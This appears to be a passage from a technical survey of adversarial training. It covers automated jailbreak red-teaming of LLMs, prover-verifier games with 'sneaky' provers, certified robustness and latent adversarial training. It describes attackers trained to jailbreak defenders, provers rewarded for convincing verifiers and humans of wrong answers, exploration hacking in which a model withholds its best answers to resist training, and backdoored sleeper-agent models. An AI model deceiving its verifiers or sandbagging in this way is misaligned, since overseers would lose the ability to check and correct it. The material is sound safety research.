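| AdvGRPO | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
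| AdvGRPO | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

The original model's success rate on HarmBench ranges from 18.8 to 31.6 per cent across the three sets of tests, so small differences between sets mean little. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defender with scores copied from the AdvGame paper, and in this comparison AdvGRPO appears much less prone than AdvGame to refuse harmless requests. Part of that difference existed before training, because the original model answered 95.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests in one set of tests and 82.4 per cent in the other.

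AdvGame's defender was far more robust than Self-RedTeam's in AdvGame's own tests, which provide the clearest comparison. AdvGame's lead over AdvGRPO on WildJailbreak is harder to interpret because AdvGame took its harmful seeds from the same collection as the test, while AdvGRPO took them from AdvBench.

Training against a larger attacker seems to have made the AdvGRPO defender more robust, as one would expect if the strength of the search limits robustness. It also made the defender more cautious, and the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that it answered fell from 95.6 to 88.8 per cent.

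Automated judges supplied both the training rewards and nearly all of these scores. A defender could therefore have learned to give answers that such judges generally rate highly, even if the answers are unsafe. Liu and colleagues trained a defender with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than a defender trained with WildGuard, so the gains don't come from the quirks of a single judge, though both judges could make the same mistakes. None of the three groups trained a defender with more than 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, so it is unclear how well the results apply to them.

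### Does joint training keep attacks varied?

An attacker that uses only a few kinds of attack misses most of the defender's failures. Liu and colleagues found that attacks from self-play were 17.8 per cent more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They measured diversity by comparing vectors that represent each attack's meaning. Another language model also sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of the attacks on the fixed defender, but no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play. This suggests that a defender that keeps changing forces the attacker to keep exploring. However, self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all, so a changing defender was not enough on its own.

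Bullwinkel and colleagues reported the opposite trend under joint training. Their attacker converged on a few ways of framing a request, and they suspect this is why the defender remained fairly weak on DAN, whose jailbreaks look different.

Tava (2026) tried to reproduce this collapse in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In three runs, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker was trained with GRPO and a small defender, Phi-4-mini, with DPO. The attacker was rewarded only when an attack succeeded. After every update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. *Diversity retention* is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by its value before training, so 1 means no loss. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, diversity retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose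 from almost zero to between 58 and 85 per cent.

Some of the apparent loss comes from the measure, because attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.68 to 0.72, with error ranges that reached above 0.75. Like the main measure, the change in tactics suggests that attacks became less varied. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14.4 per cent of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63.2 per cent in the last three.

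These runs had no fixed defender for comparison. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) added one, along with a joint run in which the attacker learned at half the rate.

| | Joint training | Fixed defender | Joint training, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
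| Attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

After 12 updates, joint training appears to reduce narrowing, as Self-RedTeam's results suggest. After 24, its advantage over training against a fixed defender has almost disappeared, and the jointly trained attacker has lost nearly half its diversity, a narrowing also seen in AdvGRPO. The two earlier reports are therefore compatible, since Self-RedTeam compared joint training with a fixed defender and AdvGRPO described how joint training changed over time. Unlike Tava's, however, Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed diverse throughout training. Self-RedTeam's attacker had private reasoning, a reward for keeping the seed's intent and 26,000 seeds, while Tava's reused 96 requests. No experiment has established which of these differences matters.

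Each column of the table is a single run. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their retention differed by 0.16 at that point. The figure of 0.891 looks unusually high compared with the three runs of the first study, which were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The run with a fixed defender was still below all four of these figures, so a delay is plausible, but it may be shorter than it appears in the table.

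Halving the learning rate seems mainly to slow both learning and the loss of diversity. After 12 updates, the slower attacker had kept its diversity but learned little. At attack success rates between 50 and 60 per cent, average retention of diversity was 0.71 for the slower attacker, 0.87 for ordinary joint training and 0.64 for the fixed defender, though each average covers at most four measurements.

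### Why rewarding only success narrows the search

Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward. Some attacks succeed more often than others, and GRPO makes successful attacks more likely. The next group then contains more attacks like them, and the reward doesn't favour different ones.

Suppose one tactic succeeds 30 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, and each update multiplies a tactic's probability by a factor proportional to its success rate. The odds of the first tactic then grow by half with every update. If it starts as 10 per cent of the attacks, it makes up 87 per cent of them after ten updates. The other tactics still succeed 20 per cent of the time, but together they are only 13 per cent of the attacks the defender faces.

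Several of Tava's observations fit this account. In all 72 updates of the first study, successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did. During the first 12 updates, an attack that closely resembled an earlier success was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, and the advantage was the same with a fixed defender. Towards the end, more than 80 per cent of the attacks in the joint run began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so the attacker had abandoned approaches that worked.

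The objective itself may be part of the cause. With Tava's KL weight of 0.005, a ten-percentage-point difference in success rate between two tactics would multiply the odds in favour of the more successful one by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, in the closed-form best response. The actual updates only approximate this objective, but the calculation suggests that even a perfect search would end up with a narrow set of tactics. The defender needs training on many different failures, and a best response to one fixed defender may contain only one.

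Tava did not test the explanation by changing the reward, and some of the evidence for it is weak. In the first study's runs, tactics that were overrepresented among successful attacks did not reliably become more common in the next round. It is also unclear why some attacks succeed more often. The defender may be weaker against them, or the judge, whose decisions no person checked, may be more likely to count them as successes.

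### Rewards for new attacks

If the reward causes the narrowing, the obvious remedy is to reward variety as well. In 2024 Hong and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red teaming, which adds a reward for attacks that differ from the attacker's earlier ones in wording or meaning. In the same year, Beutel and colleagues had a language model propose many different goals, then trained an attacker to pursue them and rewarded it for attacks unlike its previous attempts. Both groups produced effective attacks that were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. But they trained attackers against fixed targets, so their results do not show whether a defender trained jointly with such an attacker would become more robust.

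A reward for varied attacks can be too small or too large. Suppose two tactics have success rates of 62 and 52 per cent, and each attack receives a bonus of $\lambda$ times the share of attacks that use the other tactic. At $\lambda=0.1$ the bonus offsets the difference in success only when every attack uses the better tactic, so it has no lasting effect. At $\lambda=0.2$ the two tactics receive the same total reward when the better one makes up 75 per cent of attacks, and at $\lambda=0.5$ when it makes up 60 per cent. The bonus pulls the mix of tactics back towards this balance, much like the penalties that stop two players from circling. If the bonus is too large, the attacker can get more reward from strange attacks that fail than from familiar ones that work, so designers need to tie it to success or to the quality of the attack.

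The bonus also has to measure variety in tactics, not just in wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent methods that keep a model's choice of tokens from becoming too predictable. One, an adaptive bonus for unpredictability, increased the diversity of attacks slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the token choices varied, but the attacker's dominant strategy stayed the same. For example, a template with 20 gaps and four possible words for each has about a trillion versions, all using the same tactic. A defender that has learned to resist one version can probably resist most of the others, so this variety adds little to its training.

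Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a separate reward for strategies the attacker has not used recently, several different instructions for the attacker, or a varied pool of defenders. They also suggest giving the defender jailbreaks from outside sources, which would broaden its training even if the attacker's strategies stayed narrow. They tested none of these. Tava's training program had a setting for a novelty reward, but it stayed at zero in every run. Turning it on and comparing the diversity of attacks at the same success rate would directly test whether the attacker's original reward caused the lack of variety.

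## Training a verifier against a dishonest prover

A weak model, the verifier, may be able to check a claim it could not have worked out itself if a stronger model, the prover, argues for it. The verifier is the learner, and the prover becomes an adversary whenever it argues for a false claim. The verifier is reliable only if no prover can convince it of a false claim, so training it depends on the same search for a best response as other adversarial training. In experiments on small puzzles, school mathematics and computer programs, trained verifiers became harder to fool, but the tests covered only a few of the provers that might fool them.

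### Completeness and soundness

Suppose a strong model writes a program and a weaker, trusted model has to decide whether the program meets its specification. The two exchange messages, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. Complexity theorists have studied such exchanges since 1985 under the name of interactive proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, apply the standard definition to neural networks. A verifier and a prover form a valid proof system if they meet two conditions, with $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$:

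- **Completeness:** for every true claim, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ after talking to this prover.
- **Soundness:** for every false claim, the verifier rejects with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ after talking to any prover at all.

A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts a fraction $q$ of claims at random rejects true claims at rate $1-q$ and accepts false ones at rate $q$. These errors add up to 1, so a valid system is one that beats guessing even in the worst case. The errors can be large because repeating the exchange reduces them. If $\epsilon_c=0.1$ and $\epsilon_s=0.4$, the verifier can run the exchange 20 times with fresh randomness and accept the claim only if it accepts in at least 13 runs. It then accepts a false claim at most about 2 per cent of the time and rejects a true one less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

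Completeness needs only one good prover. Soundness is a statement about all of them:

$$\epsilon_s=\max_{p'}\ \max_{x\ \text{false}}\ \Pr[\,v\ \text{accepts}\ x\ \text{after talking to}\ p'\,].$$

The maximum over $p'$ is the prover's best response to a fixed verifier $v$. Testing $v$ against one trained prover gives a lower bound on $\epsilon_s$, just as a trained opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability.

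### Who commits first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) modelled the exchange between prover and verifier as a game between two networks. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when that answer is wrong. Their rewards align on true claims and conflict on false ones, so the game isn't zero-sum and the order of moves matters.

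If the prover commits first, it does best by sending uninformative messages. Suppose half the claims are true and the prover's loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero on false claims, and the prover's loss is infinite. If every message is the same, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is 1.

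If the verifier commits first, it can announce that it will accept only evidence that exists solely for true claims. The prover's best response is then to supply that evidence whenever it can. Anil and colleagues proved that, when a perfect protocol exists and the verifier chooses its strategy before seeing the claim, the verifier-led Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If both players choose simultaneously, every such protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless ones. For example, the verifier may ignore all messages while the prover sends noise, and neither gains by changing strategy alone.

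They nevertheless trained their networks towards a Nash equilibrium, because the gradients for the Stackelberg version took too much computation. They then tested whether the result was also sound. The verifier might have reached high accuracy during training only by learning to spot some giveaway in that particular prover's messages, so they froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly.

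In one task, each 10-by-10-pixel image contained a small plus sign, either red or blue. The prover argued that the plus was blue, and the verifier could look at only part of the image. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one and otherwise pointed to the most convincing patch it could find. The frozen verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0 against both. The paper's tables label this score precision, but it must be the share of false claims rejected, because the second verifier accepted every true claim, so its precision could not have been zero.

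These scores are the best of four training runs, each measured at its best point, and Anil and colleagues report that the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. The scores show that training can find a sound protocol for a toy task, but give little indication of how reliably it does so.

### Proof systems as equilibria

The 2021 theorem assumes that an error-free verifier exists. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that without this assumption, the match between equilibria and valid proof systems fails. One reason is that both players' losses are averages over claims. Suppose only 1 per cent of claims are false. A verifier that errs on 10 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones is valid, with errors adding up to 0.2. A verifier that accepts everything isn't valid, but its average loss is lower because it errs on only 1 per cent of claims.

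They therefore replace the averages with worst cases. Let $W_1$ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and $W_0$ its highest on any false claim. The losses become

$$\mathcal L^v=W_1+W_0,\qquad \mathcal L^p=W_1-W_0 .$$

The verifier's objective is to keep both errors low, while the prover's is to get true claims and at least one false claim accepted. The players may exchange many messages, whereas the earlier game allowed only one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

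The approximation can be loose, because the proof sets each player's tolerance so that the equilibrium condition amounts to errors adding up to less than 1. Training therefore doesn't have to reach the exact equilibrium, but it does have to deal with a worst-case loss and with a leader that anticipates its follower, which Hammond and Adam-Day name as the two main difficulties.

### An adversary that picks the claims

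Designers have a finite set of labelled claims, and ordinary training minimises the average loss on them. This also controls the worst case if two conditions hold. The highest loss in a large sample must be close to the highest loss over all possible claims, and the strategy with the lowest average loss must have nearly the lowest worst-case loss on the sample. The first condition fails if the sample omits even one rare program that always fools the verifier.

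Hammond and Adam-Day propose adding a third player, an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim and gets a higher reward the more often the verifier misjudges them. The adversary helps the prover on the false claim and works against both other players on the true one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the new game has the same approximate equilibria as the original, provided the verifier commits first, the prover commits second, and the adversary moves last.

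The equivalence requires an adversary that can produce any claim and always finds the worst pair. For programs, the adversary would have to write faulty code that looks correct and correct code that looks faulty, and the designers would need to know which was which. The third player lets training target the worst-case loss, but it adds a second hard search, over claims, to the existing search over messages.

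### Anticipating the prover's response

A verifier that leads can follow the Stackelberg dynamics described earlier, which include the follower's response in the leader's slope. Here each player has its own loss, so the slope becomes

$$\nabla_v\mathcal L^v-\nabla^2_{vp}\mathcal L^p\,\big(\nabla^2_{pp}\mathcal L^p\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_p\mathcal L^v ,$$

where $v$ and $p$ stand for the two players' weights. With the second term, and with the prover learning much faster than the verifier, training converges to nearby equilibria with high probability. The obstacle is again the inverse. For a prover with 7 billion weights, the matrix $\nabla^2_{pp}\mathcal L^p$, called the Hessian, has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Software can avoid writing it out, but Hammond and Adam-Day consider even the product with its inverse intractable for large provers.

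LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) needs less computation because it replaces the inverse with the prover's step size $\alpha$. The verifier's update then accounts for one gradient step by the prover instead of its full response. In a direction where the prover's loss has curvature $h$, the exact formula scales the response by $1/h$, while LOLA scales it by $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$, LOLA matches the exact formula where $h=1{,}000$ but underestimates the response tenfold where $h=100$.

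LOLA can fail to converge. One fix is to blend it with a method in which each player uses its gradient at the other's predicted next position, but this restores convergence only near stable points.

### Finding bugs with GPT-4o

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions of the game on Python programming problems. For each problem they took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. They confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Both trained for eight rounds of expert iteration, in which a model generates many exchanges and then trains on the successful ones.

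Verifiers trained in all versions of the game were modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11 per cent, came from the basic game and from a version with two provers. The two provers cannot communicate, so the verifier can cross-examine them.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of worst-case performance, so they also ran each test item ten times and counted the items that the verifier misjudged every time. If the verifier has a 50 per cent chance of misjudging an item, it will misjudge it in all ten runs about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the chance is 90 per cent, it will do so 35 per cent of the time. The count therefore picks out items that the verifier nearly always gets wrong, which repeating the exchange can't fix. Most versions had significantly fewer such items than the verifier alone, and the version with two provers had the fewest.

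This is a worst case over the test items, with the trained provers held fixed. It does not measure soundness, because that would require training new provers to fool the finished verifier.

Expert iteration also distorted the verifiers, because only exchanges that ended in a correct verdict entered the training data. Half the programs were sound, but if a verifier accepts a fifth of programs regardless of quality, four fifths of its correct verdicts are rejections. The verifier trained alone and the one that judged a debate between two opposed provers both started out accepting too few programs, and training made this worse.

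The remedy, which Hammond and Adam-Day call *stabilised* expert iteration, replaces the verifier's guess with the true label in some exchanges, and lowers the share of these exchanges as training goes on. This largely stopped the drift towards rejection. Every version of the game then had fewer items that the verifier always misjudged, and debate did particularly well.

The change also weakens the evidence that the provers help. The verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while average accuracy in the games changed little and sometimes fell. Some of the original 11 per cent advantage therefore came from comparison with a baseline weakened by the original setup.

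The paper acknowledges that none of these experiments used the theory's more advanced methods. The code experiment used no reinforcement learning, and a smaller experiment on comparing graphs left out the more advanced techniques for the worst-case loss and the Stackelberg equilibrium. The results are evidence that exchanging messages with a prover can help a verifier, but they don't test whether the theory's methods for achieving soundness work.

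### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, searched harder for incorrect solutions that would convince the verifier. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. Instructions told a single prover whether to be helpful or sneaky. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

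Each round began by training a new verifier, on solutions from all earlier provers, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A new prover then trained against that verifier until the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the helpful ones. Only the collected solutions carried over between rounds, so each verifier trained against all past provers, much as in fictitious play.

After training, Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers from each of five rounds with fresh provers that played only the sneaky role. They used three different rewards and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, and larger ones were harder to fool:

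| Verifier's training compute, relative to the prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust from round to round |

A prover as large as the verifier may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily, though Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. They describe their attacks as far from complete. Their definition of soundness is narrower than the classical one because it covers only provers from the same model family. If an attack fails within 8,000 steps, this shows at most that fooling the verifier takes more computation than that, much as KataGo took more computation to attack when it used more search.

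Kirchner and colleagues' equilibrium theorem assumes that a prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't. But a reward that met this condition trained worse than one that broke it by giving the same penalty to every solution of below-average persuasiveness. With the reward that met the condition, provers did not consistently take longer to fool later verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two prover roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

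People with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds and the sneaky prover's work less accurately. The second result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, but it is consistent with a warning from Hammond and Adam-Day that this kind of training gives a powerful model practice in misleading others, which it might then use on people.

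### Separating the answer from the argument

The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, scoring about 60 per cent where that model scored about 80. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by splitting the prover in two. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is given the true answer and argues for a different one.

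In the Stackelberg equilibria led by the verifier, the translator provably always keeps the solver's answer, and the protocol is provably complete and sound. When the solver is wrong, both roles defend a false answer, which a sound verifier rejects. The verifier can therefore flag the solver's mistakes without the translator having to correct them.

Kim and Lee tested their method on school mathematics, with Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters. The solver alone got 57.0 per cent of problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9 per cent. Their own version of the 2024 method reached 22.3 per cent. They acknowledge that this version had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap.

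The evidence on robustness is weaker. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing lies in the second round than in the first, but the paper reports only those two rounds and no test of whether people find the translations easier to check. The design seems to preserve accuracy, but it does not solve the problem of finding the best lie.

### A prover that holds back

All these methods assume that the adversary performs as well as it can. A capable model might instead withhold its best answers so that training does not change its behaviour. AISI calls this exploration hacking. In a debate, for example, a model might be able to make the argument that exposes a flaw but not use it. AISI proposes to check for this by freezing one player and training its opponent further. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. The check has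 no results so far, and it depends on how well the opponent searches, since a weak opponent would also leave the reward unchanged.

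## What can replace a search that fails

Designers who can't find the worst input can instead calculate an upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs, let the adversary alter the model's internal activations rather than its inputs, give human attackers better tools, or estimate the failure rate without finding a failure. Only the upper bound can rule out failures caused by an opponent who chooses the input, and in practice it has covered small changes to images.

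### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in a network could take, one layer at a time. It can be done by hand for the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate branch and bound, which computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-0.5)$$

for $\delta$ between −1 and 1.

1. The first unit receives a number between −1 and 1, so it outputs between 0 and 1.
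2. The second receives a number between −1.5 and 0.5, so it outputs between 0 and 0.5.
3. The network's output is therefore at most $1-2\times0=1$ and at least $0-2\times0.5=-1$.

This proves, without any search, that no allowed input pushes the output above 1. The true maximum is 0.5, and the bound is loose because it combines the first unit's output at $\delta=1$ with the second unit's output at $\delta\le0.5$, which no single input can produce. The relaxed linear program gave a bound of 0.75 for the same network. If a failure means an output above 0.8, that bound is tight enough to prove the network safe, while the interval bound of 1 is too loose.

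The intervals can also be exact. If $\delta$ stays between −0.4 and 0.4, the second unit is always inactive, and the method gives the correct maximum of 0.4. Deep networks are harder because the overestimate grows exponentially with the number of layers (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024, *CTBENCH*).

### Training on the bound

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss that PGD finds, which is at most the true worst-case loss. Certified training lowers a bound on the other side:

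$$L_{\text{PGD}}\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ L_{\text{interval}} .$$

If the right-hand side is low, the worst-case loss must be low too. The computation carries two numbers per unit instead of one, so it takes about twice as much work as an ordinary prediction and far less than seven steps of PGD.

Without such training, a verifier can often certify little. Mao and colleagues trained seven-layer convolutional networks with PGD and allowed a verifier 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified none of the first ten images in any of the five combinations of data set and budget.

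Training on intervals alone makes a network too conservative, so recent methods mix the interval loss with an adversarial one. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a teacher with PGD. They then train a student network to predict on attacked images what the teacher predicts on the originals, while also lowering the student's interval loss. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but an exact verifier checks the finished student, so its certified accuracy is still proven.

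| Images and budget per pixel | Teacher, unaltered | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, unaltered | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

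On CIFAR-10 with the larger budget, no future attack can reduce the student's accuracy on these images below 35.8 per cent, which is less than a point below its accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher's 42.0 per cent has no such guarantee. Gaining this guarantee reduced the student's accuracy on unaltered photographs by 20 points, though the loss on handwritten digits was tiny.

SortNet, a network that doesn't use ReLU units, had the highest certified accuracy in the comparison at that budget, 40.4 per cent. The best adversarially trained network kept far more, roughly 74 per cent, under AutoAttack. Some of the gap comes from the adversarially trained network's size and synthetic training data, so the gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a certificate.

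### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Since intervals are so loose, tighter bounds ought to train better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares several bounding methods on the same digit classifier with a budget of 0.3. It scores tightness by how much each method can certify on an ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means a tighter bound.

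| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

They also proved that a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with a strictly tighter bound as with a looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals but still did worse, so the cause must be how gradient descent handles the loss.

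CROWN shows one cause. For a unit that may be active or inactive, it uses a straight line as a lower limit on the output, chosen according to which end of the input range is farther from zero. If the input runs from −1.001 to 1, the line is flat at zero. If a tiny change in the weights shifts the range to −1 to 1.001, the line becomes the input itself, and the lower limit at the left end jumps from 0 to −1. The gradient before the jump gives no information about the limit after it. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, so training on them avoids such jumps.

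*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports this explanation, because averaging the loss over random perturbations improved training with tight bounds. The paradox has exceptions. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a version of CROWN-IBP beat plain intervals in three of five settings. But the strongest methods in that benchmark still build on intervals, as do the 2026 student networks. Tight bounds remain the better choice for checking a network after training.

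### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, runs the ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other label at most $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean length below

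$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses the least robust classifier that fits these probabilities. With two labels, this classifier splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's change. Moving the image a distance $d$ towards the boundary lowers the top label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $d=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Since this is the worst case, the theorem holds for any base classifier, however large.

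Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of an incorrect certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. The number of copies also limits the radius, which at this confidence cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$ even if the network gives all 100,000 the same label. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

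Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have eased that conflict. Carlini and colleagues introduced a method that uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) added a second smoothed classifier that sets the noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the noise level can't change and the radius within which the label can't change.

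| Radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 | With a denoiser, best fixed noise | With a denoiser, noise chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The adaptive version never beats the best fixed noise at these radii, but it covers them all with one system. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image, which limits the certified radius to about $3.2\sigma$, so a fixed noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ certifies nothing at radius 2.

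Smoothing also slows ordinary predictions, and the classifier sometimes abstains from making one. With 100 copies, the 2019 classifier needed 0.15 seconds per picture and abstained on 12 per cent of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An adversary can force an abstention by altering an image until the top two labels are nearly tied. Cohen and colleagues say the theorem could be adapted to certify a radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead.

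A more basic objection is that these percentages can't be compared with those for a pixel budget of 8, because the certificates cover a different set of changes. A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 colour steps each, but if it is spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet picture, it alters each by less than one step. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a length of about 12, far outside these certificates.

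Networks can also be designed to have a limited slope. If the output never changes faster than the input, the top label's lead over the others gives a safe radius without sampling, so there is no chance of an unlucky estimate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks from matrices that preserve length and trained them with up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, the largest classified 41.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly and had 22.4 per cent certified at radius 1, while an earlier network of the same kind had 14.2 per cent certified. The 22.4 per cent is less than half of what smoothing certifies at that radius. But accuracy was still rising with size, so network size alone no longer rules out a certificate. Hu and colleagues note that attention, the operation on which language models rely, has no straightforward limit on its slope, so applying the method to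 those models would need another step.

### Attacks on internal activations

Some failures cannot be found by any search over inputs. For example, a model might misbehave only when the prompt contains the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. If nobody can compute the factors, no adversary can write the prompt, though someone might learn them later.

In 2019 Paul Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it describes a kind of input, such as "a prompt containing the correct factors", rather than producing a concrete one. Later that year Evan Hubinger developed the idea, which he called relaxed adversarial training. He wrote the quantity to minimise as the probability that an input fits the description multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. If one prompt in a million fits and the model would misbehave on 90 per cent of those,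 the product is $9\times10^{-7}$. Training could lower this number without anyone having written such a prompt. But an overseer would have to estimate the second probability from the model's internal workings, and no known method does this reliably for large models.

Latent adversarial training is a practical relative of this proposal. The first layers of a network turn an input into activations $h_\theta(x)$, and the remaining layers $g_\theta$ turn those into an output. The adversary changes the activations:

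$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Activations can change by small amounts, so an adversary that perturbs them can follow gradients even when the input is text. If some internal feature represents the presence of a backdoor's trigger, the adversary may be able to activate that feature without finding the trigger.

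Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on image classification, language understanding and text generation. It could make models more robust to planted backdoors and new classes of attack without examples of either. They also found that robustness training sometimes made a model worse at handling unfamiliar failures. In a targeted version, the adversary steers the activations towards a chosen harmful behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that, without knowing the trigger, this version removed backdoors from language models more effectively than existing methods. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had failed to remove them. The targeted version also protected against jailbreaks with far less computation than training on text attacks.

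An attack on activations may produce values that no real input can produce. Take an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units that output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At least one output is always zero, so their sum never exceeds 1. Suppose the model fails when the sum exceeds 1.2. At $x=1$ the activations are (1, 0), and an adversary that adds 0.5 to the second makes the model fail, although no input can. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason, since they also ignore how the units depend on each other.

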